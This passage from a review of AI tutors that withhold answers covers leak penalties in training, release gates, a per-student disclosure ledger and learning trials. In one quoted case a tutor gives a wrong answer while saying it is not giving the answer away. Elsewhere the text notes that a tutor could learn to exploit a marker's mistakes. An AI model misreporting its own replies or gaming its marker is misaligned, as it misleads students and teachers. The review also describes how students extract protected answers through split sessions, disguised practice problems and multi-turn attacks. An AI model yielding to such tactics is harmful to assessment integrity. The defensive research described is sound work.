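Suppose that a student always succeeds after being told the answer, and succeeds 40% of the time after careful guidance. Telling then scores $1 - \lambda$ on average and guiding scores 0.4, so telling scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.6. If $\lambda$ is at least 1, a rejected conversation can never score higher than an accepted one.

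The researchers trained a tutor at each of six penalties and tested them on 500 new problems.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rise in student's solve rate, in points | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting reduced the student's improvement by 15 points and removed nearly all the leaks. Even the most cautious tutor helped the student more than the untrained one did. But the penalty is an imprecise control, since the tutor trained at 0.75 leaked less than those trained at 1.0 and 1.25. A developer would therefore have to train several tutors and test each one. The researchers estimate that each training run costs about $400.

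The 15 points probably overstate what students lose. The student could reread the conversation during its final attempts, so a tutor that stated the answer got credit when the student copied it.

The judges also did not check whether the tutor was right, and in one conversation that the paper presents as good guidance, it was wrong. A student pressed the square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9. The original number was therefore 81, and the correct result was 81², or 6,561. The tutor said that "the correct answer would have been 81", added that it was not giving the answer away, and congratulated the student on repeating 81.

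### Making the student use what it wrote

Macina and colleagues changed the test to make copying useless. After the conversation, their student tries a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and every message from the tutor is hidden. Only what the student wrote in its own turns can help. The reward is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

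$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A student that goes from solving 20% of attempts to 60% has a gain of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference between the two rates. If the tutor says anything false or hands over the solution, the conversation receives a fixed penalty instead. The tutor does not see the reference solution, so it has to work the problem out itself.

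The new test alone did not stop the tutor from giving away answers, even though doing so no longer helped. A small tutor trained without the fixed penalty gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with it. The students' gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Without the penalty, giving away the answer neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, so training left the habit in place. The comparison rests on one training run for each version.

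Training a stronger tutor, with 27 billion parameters, improved several measures of teaching quality but left its leak rate at 9%. On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the answer in 5% of conversations without any such training. The 2025 tutor leaked it in 83% and its untrained base model in 93%. That base model had leaked in only 29.3% of conversations in the earlier study, but the two studies used different judges and conditions, so their leak rates are not comparable.

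After training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, which is a part of good tutoring that the leak rate does not measure. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for reducing support to prepare students for the next one.

*PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor with a judge that sees the reference solution. The judge scores control of leaks as one of eight qualities, alongside others such as accuracy and emotional support, rather than applying a fixed penalty for a leak. Depending on the weights, the tutor could make up for a leak by doing well on the other qualities.

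### A gate that checks each reply

Training makes leaks less likely, but it cannot stop a particular reply from reaching a student. A release gate can, because it checks each reply before the student sees it. The checking defence that Zhao and colleagues tried on arithmetic tutors is a simple release gate. Kadir built a more elaborate one that specifies in advance what each reply may contain.

Before the tutor writes anything, the system chooses one of five levels of help. At the lowest, the tutor may only ask for the student's next step. The next three allow it, respectively, to set up a smaller goal, state a relevant concept without applying it, or name a procedure for the student to carry out. The highest allows a full worked answer and requires authorisation for that problem.

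The tutor then drafts a reply, $y$. A program checks it for forbidden numbers, equations and operations. In the high-assurance version, a model also compares the draft and the whole conversation, $H$, with the reference solution. The student receives

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } P(y) = 1 \text{ and } V(y, H) = 1 \\ F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P$ is the program's verdict, $V$ is the model's verdict and $F$ is a fixed safe reply for that level of help. If either check breaks down, the student also receives $F$. The system logs the draft, both verdicts and the final reply, so a teacher can later find out which part failed. This is why Kadir calls the design auditable.

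Kadir tested it on 599 drafts from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. Three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked the replies for leaks and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 2. A leak counted if at least two of the models flagged it.

| Tutor and gate | Replies replaced | Leaks flagged | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no gate | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, program and model checks | 505 | 14 | 1.38 |
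| Gemini 3.5, strictest gate | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5, no reference in its prompt, no gate | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |

The strictest gate withheld far too much, replacing 97% of the drafts, including at least 400 that the judges had not flagged. The last row shows a different tutor with a different prompt, so the comparison is not controlled, but that tutor had few flagged leaks and lost almost no helpfulness. A school would do well to try a better tutor, without the reference in its prompt, before adding a gate this strict.

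The program alone replaced 503 drafts and left 11 flagged leaks, so adding the model that reads the conversation brought no measurable benefit. However, this test used single replies, which gave that model little conversation to read. In a later test with 480 attacks, a third of them over several turns, the full gate cut flagged leaks from 42 to 8. It replaced 336 of 800 replies, and helpfulness fell by 0.19.

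Three people rated a sample of 240 replies. By majority vote, 27% of replies contained leaks without the gate, compared with 13% with it. The automatic judges had caught only about a tenth of the replies that people considered leaks, so the zero in the table means only that the judges flagged nothing. All three people found the gated replies less helpful, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

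### A ledger of what each student has seen

A student can get around a gate that checks only one conversation by opening another. Muttineni and colleagues studied students who ask for one step per session, and students who ask for a full solution to a "practice" problem that is the assigned problem with different numbers. The practice solution contains none of the protected values, so a gate that checks for those values will release it. Kadir's system lists worked examples of this kind among the things it may permit.

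Their remedy is a disclosure ledger, a record kept for each student across sessions. It works on a solution represented as a graph, in which every step has a value, a type of calculation and links to the steps it depends on. In one of their problems, a bus travels for 3 hours at 54 km per hour and 2 hours at 41 km per hour, and passengers pay 7 cents per kilometre. The student has to find the total fare.

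| Step | Calculation | Type | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 54 × 3 = 162 km | multiply | – |
| $v_2$ | 41 × 2 = 82 km | multiply | – |
| $v_3$ | 162 + 82 = 244 km | add | $v_1$, $v_2$ |
| $v_4$ | 244 × 7 = 1,708 cents | multiply | $v_3$ |

For each student, the ledger stores the values that the tutor has disclosed ($D$), the types of calculation it has shown in worked solutions ($M$) and the steps for which the student has submitted a correct value ($S$). It also counts refusals. From the first two, the gate works out the set $C$ of steps that the student could now complete. It starts with the disclosed steps and keeps adding others:

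$$C_0 = D, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{\text{steps of a type in } M \text{ whose inputs all lie in } C_i\}$$

The inputs of a step are the steps it depends on, and $C$ is the set once it stops growing. The student can complete a step if the tutor has given its value, or if the tutor has shown the method and the student can complete all of the step's inputs.

When the tutor drafts a reply, the gate adds what the reply would disclose and calculates the new set, $C'$. It withholds the reply if $C'$ includes the final answer. Otherwise it releases the reply as long as

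$$\frac{a}{n} \le \tau$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps outside $S$, and $a$ is the number of those that $C'$ includes. The budget, $\tau$, limits how much of the student's remaining work the tutor may do. Muttineni and colleagues mostly set $\tau$ to 0.5. If a reply fails, the student gets a guiding question about the earliest blocked step.

| The student so far | The draft reply | Steps in $C'$ | Share of remaining work | Decision |
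|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen nothing | States 162 | $v_1$ | 1/4 | release |
| Was told 162 and 82 in earlier sessions | States 244 | $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ | 3/4 | withhold |
| Worked out 162 and 82 alone | States 244 | $v_3$ | 1/2 | release |
| Has seen nothing | Solves a bus problem with other numbers | all four | 4/4 | withhold |

In the last row, the practice solution reveals no values from the assigned problem, but it shows how to multiply and add. The student could then work out $v_1$ and $v_2$, then $v_3$, and then the fare. The gate detects the practice problem because its solution has the same graph as the assigned problem's.

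The formula treats the same reply differently in the second and third rows, which rewards students for doing their own work. But it can also penalise progress. A student who was told 162 and 82 might then work out 244 and enter only that number. The disclosed steps would now be two of the three that remain, or 67%, so the gate would withhold even "yes, 244 km is right". Dividing by all the steps in the problem would avoid this.

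Muttineni and colleagues tested the ledger with two small tutors, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 60 four-step problems. The leak rate is the share of attempts that ended with the learner having the final answer.

| Measure | Tutor | No gate | Gate that resets each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks through changed numbers | Qwen | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Leaks through changed numbers | Phi | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
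| Leaks through one step per session | Qwen | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Leaks through one step per session | Phi | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Honest learners who finished | Qwen | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Honest learners who finished | Phi | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The ledger was the only gate that reduced leaks through practice problems. It did not further reduce leaks from requests split across sessions, because the simpler gate had already stopped most of them. But it helped a little in a simulation with problems of four to eight steps and twelve sessions, where it lowered leaks from split requests from 33.8% to 24.6%. A tighter budget of 0.25 lowered them to 13.6%, but the share of problems that weaker honest learners finished fell from 94.0% to 85.9%.

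Most of the remaining leaks came from practice problems that the system failed to recognise. The model that turned each problem into a graph matched 82% of them to the original. When the two small tutors did this job themselves, they matched only 72% and 57%, and leaks rose to 0.20 and 0.43. Students can also get round the ledger by opening a second account.

The 98% figure calls for caution because the learners followed scripts and the problems came from six templates. The honest learners asked for hints and, after two failures, for help with a single step. They never asked for a worked example, which the ledger would have blocked even though studying one is an ordinary way to learn a method. A stronger tutor would not necessarily leak less through practice problems, since the instructions forbade only final answers to homework.

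### Explanations, proofs and essays

The gates with the best results look for numbers. The spoon question has none, so its check has to depend on meaning. The judging instructions in EduFair-Bench include a similar physics case, in which a tutor says that wind pushes sand up one face of a dune and gravity pulls it down the other. This counts as leaking the answer if the student had not yet reasoned that far. A model can apply such a definition, but less reliably than a program can find a number. Kadir tried the model check on 100 disguised leaks, and it missed 17.

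A ledger for the spoon question could treat the three marking points as steps. Instead of changing the numbers, the tutor could switch to a question about a metal railing and a wooden bench on a cold morning, but explaining that question in full would reveal the marking point Ben is missing. The budget should also be zero on assessed work. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the tutor could tell Carla that both spoons are at the same temperature, because that is only one step of three, even though it is worth a mark.

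Separating the marker from the feedback writer is easier to set up here, but it would hide the teacher's particular marking points better than the physics, because any capable model can already produce the physics without seeing the reference answer. Reinforcement learning would need a program or model to mark the student's explanation after each conversation, and the tutor could learn to exploit that marker's mistakes.

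| Design | Proof | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | misses reworded steps | has no fixed answer to mask |
| Separate feedback writer | works best if the writer cannot find the proof itself | good fit, since the criteria need not contain an answer |
| Reinforcement learning | needs a reliable way to check the student's proof | depends on essay marks, where graders are weakest |
| Release gate | has to recognise other valid proofs | can limit the kind of help, such as writing sentences for the student |
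| Ledger | possible if someone can list the steps | poor fit |

A graph suits proofs because their steps depend on each other, but a theorem often has several valid proofs. If a ledger is built from only one of them, a tutor could give away another undetected. The logic tutor that Yasir and colleagues used avoids this problem because 15 rules generate every possible step. Muttineni and colleagues acknowledge that proofs and essays would need their own ways of building graphs, and nobody has measured how well those would work.

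For an essay, the design should protect the student's own thinking and wording. A separate writer could receive the note "the second paragraph makes a claim without evidence" and ask the student what would support the claim. Kadir's lower levels of help also suit essays, because a rule against supplying content works even when there is no correct answer.

Another kind of gate considers what the student knows instead of what the reply contains. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, map the concepts in a subject and the order in which students need to learn them. Their system may give a direct solution only if

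$$\text{Req}(q) \subseteq s$$

where $\text{Req}(q)$ is every concept that question $q$ depends on and $s$ is the set that the student has mastered. Otherwise it has to teach a missing concept. They report that this made tutors much safer against two kinds of manipulation while still giving solutions to nearly all the students who qualified for them. They tested it on linear algebra, but the rule needs no single value to check and could cover proofs. It is the wrong rule for an exam question that a university wants to reuse, because the strongest students would receive the solution and could pass it on.

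## Studies of what withheld-answer feedback does for learners

A low leak rate doesn't show that students learn, because a tutor can hide every answer and still leave them confused. Occasional leaks don't rule out good teaching either. Researchers have to test students later, without help, to measure learning, but few do. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only 10 measured whether people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

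### Earlier research on feedback and hints

Research on feedback, which long predates language models, does not always support hiding the answer. After a mistake, students often learn more from seeing the correct answer than from being told only that they were wrong.

In older tutoring software, the last hint in a series often gave the answer, and some students clicked straight through to it without reading the others. They got the answer without doing the thinking that the hints were meant to prompt.

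The best amount of help also depends on what the student already knows. Beginners often learn more from studying a worked solution than from struggling with a problem they have no method for. This advantage shrinks as students become more capable and can reverse, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar balance, in which struggling with a problem helps students only if they have enough support to avoid frustration and repeated useless attempts, but students who passively receive solutions may put in too little effort to learn from them.

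### An unrestricted chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

The best-known trial is reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics with one of three kinds of help. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, with a short instruction to tutor the student. A third group had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. After each practice period, the students sat an exam without any help, and each exam question closely matched a practice problem.

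The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports results on a scale from 0 to 1. Each chatbot's figure in the table is the average for students without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The hint-giving tutor raised practice marks by 127% and left exam marks almost unchanged, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. Practice marks alone would have made both chatbots look very successful. Hints seem to have prevented the harm to exam marks without producing a clear benefit.

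The two chatbots also differed in the information they were given. The prompt for the hint-giving tutor contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The unrestricted chatbot had neither, and when the researchers tested it on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. These errors probably explain most of the gap in practice marks. In an analysis that allowed for the unrestricted chatbot's error rate on each problem, the estimated gain on problems it never got wrong was 0.36 with that chatbot and 0.34 with the hint-giving tutor.

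Bastani and colleagues argue that the chatbot's errors did not cause the poor exam marks. If students had studied its faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the matching exam questions, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. The researchers conclude that students were copying. The most common message to the unrestricted chatbot was "What is the answer?", and students had a reason to copy because practice marks counted towards their grades.

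This explanation is plausible, but the same analysis leaves some doubt. On problems that the unrestricted chatbot never got wrong, its estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.035, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.09 to a gain of about 0.02. A fourth group, whose chatbot had the correct solutions and could share them freely, would have separated the effect of withholding answers from the effect of being right.

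The hint-giving tutor also revealed more than the strictest definitions of a leak allow. It had to ask for the student's work before helping, but it could then supply the next step, and it told students whether their answers were correct. The trial supports withholding the full solution until a student has done some work, but it provides no evidence for hiding every decisive step.

### Guided correction or a worked solution

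A larger trial in Tennessee came closer to comparing guiding pupils with showing them the answer. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 to versions of NUMI, a program for practising mathematics. When pupils made a mistake, the versions without AI showed them a worked solution, while those with AI used a tutor designed to avoid direct answers, which asked questions and took them through the problem in steps. Half of each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a requirement the researchers call the mastery rule.

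The table shows the effect of the AI tutor on pupils under the mastery rule, in the first of two exercises.

| Measure | Effect of the AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Chance that the next question after a mistake was correct | 8.5 points higher |
| Further attempts needed to reach a correct answer | 0.96 fewer |
| Time needed to reach a correct answer | 2.88 minutes longer |
| Score on a matching question a week later | 3.1 points higher (40.2% against 37.0%) |

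The first two results are weaker evidence for guidance than they appear, because they compare what happened after mistakes, and the AI tutor also affected who made mistakes and when. Pupils with the tutor could also ask for a hint before starting some questions. Such hints could account for most of their advantage on the second question after an earlier mistake. On the third question, the advantage fell from 9.4 to 5.9 points after the most cautious adjustment but remained statistically significant.

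The result a week later is a better measure of learning, but it is only suggestive. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time if the tutor had no effect, and the tutor made almost no difference among pupils who were free to move on after mistakes. The test was also too short, with one question for each exercise. With a single question, a trial would need nearly 4,000 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and only about 1,500 pupils had both the tutor and the mastery rule. Still, a 3-point gain would be worth having, since practising the topic raised scores by only about 4 points among pupils with neither the tutor nor the rule.

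Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row by almost 29 percentage points, but it did not improve their results a week later. A tutoring system that treats a short run of correct answers as proof of learning could easily be wrong about what a pupil has learned.

Both groups saw solutions, so the trial does not strictly compare hiding the answer with showing it. After a first mistake, pupils with AI had to take part in reaching the solution, whereas the others could just read it. After later mistakes, pupils with AI sometimes reviewed it directly too. The trial therefore suggests that how a tutor reveals a solution may matter as much as whether it does.

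Research on human tutoring also gives some support for guiding students instead of telling them the answer. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, a program that suggests replies to tutors as they teach. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were more likely to master the topic. The suggestions may have improved the tutoring in other ways, so the students' gains cannot be attributed to withholding answers alone.

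### A homework tutor that often gave the answer

A GPT-4 tutor that regularly revealed answers did no measurable harm in an Italian school. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, randomly assigned 76 students in four English classes to do their weekly homework either as usual or in a chat with the tutor. The trial lasted about eight weeks, with multiple-choice tests before and after.

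Overall, the students with the tutor improved by a quarter of a standard deviation more than the others, which could easily be chance. The whole difference came from the third-year classes, where it was 0.6 of a standard deviation, while in the fifth year it was zero. The third-year result is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a benefit but not for harm. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The third-year sample was also small, with only 39 students.

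The chats covered 1,549 questions. By GPT-4o's count, students solved 940 immediately, and the tutor revealed the answer to 365, which is 24% of all questions and about 60% of those that students did not solve immediately. The tutor typically revealed the answer after about two attempts, much like Rori's rule of showing a worked solution after a second wrong answer.

The study doesn't show that the reveals caused the third-year gain, because the other students did their homework alone and the benefit may have come from getting any feedback at all. Third-year students who typed more also tended to learn more, and once Vanzo and colleagues allowed for the number of words typed, having the tutor made no significant difference. This is consistent with the tutor helping by getting students to do more work, but keener students may simply have typed more.

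### Which feedback helps students revise

A trial of a whole tutor cannot show which parts of its feedback helped. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of feedback on 321 Japanese high school students doing biology homework over the winter break. The students answered seven multiple-choice questions and could keep revising until they were right. GPT-5 wrote the feedback in advance, with one message of each kind for each of the 37 answer options, and was supposed to guide students without revealing the answer.

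Feedback in the plain style included whether the answer was right and an explanation of the gap in the student's reasoning. The other five styles added elements such as praise, a checklist of steps or facts from beyond the syllabus. The researchers read all 222 messages and found that 29 (13%) indirectly pointed to the correct answer. They left these out of their main analysis, then checked what difference that made. The table gives the share of students who corrected a wrong first answer at the next attempt.

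| Style of feedback | Messages that leaked, of 37 | Corrected, all messages | Corrected, leaks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| Key terms highlighted | 2 | 53.0% | 58.2% |
| Every step of the reasoning covered | 9 | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| Facts beyond the syllabus | 0 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Praise and encouragement | 2 | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| Concrete steps and checklists | 9 | 49.0% | 46.9% |

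Plain feedback ranked first whether or not messages that leaked the answer were included. With every message included, all five additions did significantly worse than the plain style. With the leaks excluded, highlighted terms were no longer clearly worse, and full coverage was borderline. Excluding leaks also removed different questions from different styles, so the last column compares the styles on slightly different material.

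The leaks seem to have helped students surprisingly little. About 51% of students corrected their answer after a message that leaked, compared with about 54% after one that did not (calculated from the figures in the table and the number of students behind each). Leaks were especially common on questions that asked students to match causes with effects, which may have been harder. The leaks were also indirect, so students still had to work out which option the message implied. A leak that an expert notices may be no use to a confused student, which is a reason to have students as well as experts judge what a hint gives away.

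These results don't measure lasting learning, because the students revised the same question straight after reading the feedback. With about five options per question, a student who guessed again after one wrong answer would be right about a quarter of the time. Furuhashi and colleagues point out that their measure may favour feedback that steers students towards the answer over feedback that deepens their understanding.

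Students' opinions of the feedback were not a reliable guide to its effects, so a school that chooses a tutor by asking students which one helped most could choose badly. Students rated the checklists fairly highly, although the checklists helped their revisions less than plain feedback did. In the Turkish study, students with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less, although they had. Those with the hint-giving tutor believed they had done better on the exam, but they had not.

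### The case for releasing the answer

People can still learn when they are shown how to solve a problem. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared mathematics help from ChatGPT, which drew on worked solutions, with help from human tutors and with no help. Among 274 participants, those with ChatGPT's help gained 17%, and those with no help gained 1.85%. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' help did not differ significantly.

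AI tutors without elaborate safeguards can also do well. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people preparing for the GRE admissions test. Some spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors that had only short, general instructions, some with a human tutor, and some watching unrelated videos. On a new test taken without help straight afterwards, the AI tutors' students improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video group, and by about as much as the human tutors' students.

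The experiment did not vary whether the tutors could give answers, so it is not evidence that disclosure is harmless. But it shows that learning from a lightly prompted model does not always cause the harm seen in Turkey. The models were three years newer, and the hour-long tutoring session had no set exercises to hand in for a grade. Either difference could have affected the result.

In ordinary use, language models disclose a great deal to students. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course by how directly each reply helped. More than 95% either explained the material or solved the problem. The level of help added little to predictions of the students' results on three later exams, after accounting for earlier achievement and how the students behaved in the conversations. This is weak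 evidence that the level of help makes no difference, because too few replies gave less help to allow a good comparison.

How much students learn from a model may be related to what they ask it for. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite research on coding classes in which students who asked a model for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. This is only a correlation, and students who want explanations may be better learners anyway. The finding is consistent with the Turkish trial, where the problem seems to have come from students who took the answer and moved on.

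Withholding answers also takes time. In Tennessee, the AI tutor added nearly three minutes to each recovery from a mistake, so a pupil who made five separate mistakes would have lost about 14 minutes of a 50-minute class. Pupils with the tutor did reach fewer questions. The extra time may be worthwhile if the guidance is good, but a student given vague hints gets little from it and may give up. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the hint-giving tutor in Turkey may have produced no gain because students lost interest once they realised it would not give them the answers.

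### When to release it

The evidence favours releasing the answer to a practice question once a student has made a genuine attempt and a hint has failed. Before then, the student might still find the answer, and the tutor can't know what the difficulty is. Afterwards, another hint on the same point is likely to waste time, particularly if the student lacks the knowledge it relies on. For example, Carla thinks metal stores cold. If she has held a thermometer against both spoons and still can't explain the result, she needs someone to tell her how heat moves from her hand into the metal.

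This rule is inferred from several studies, because no trial kept the tutor the same and varied only when it released the answer. The right number of attempts is therefore unknown. Two is common, but a student can easily get the solution by typing two random answers. Asking for a line of working or a reason would test effort better, and the hint-giving tutor in Turkey asked students to show their work before it helped.

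The tutor should then set a new question that the student has to answer alone. For Carla, it could ask why a tiled floor feels colder than a rug in the same room. If she can explain that, rather than only repeat the sentence about spoons, the worked solution has probably taught her something. In Turkey, students with the unrestricted chatbot could move from one practice problem to the next without this check, and their weakness showed only in the exam.

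Models are not yet good at judging when a student needs more help. *TutorMoments* tests them on moments from real tutoring conversations where experienced mathematics teachers had noted what the student needed. With minimal instructions, the models often helped too much and rarely challenged students who were ready for more. Better instructions improved this considerably, but large differences between models remained. A school may therefore do better to set its own rule for when to release the answer than to let the model decide.

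Exam questions that a university will reuse are an exception, and their answers have to stay hidden. The tutor can still teach the same idea by giving a full worked solution to a different question, if that solution does not reveal the protected answer.
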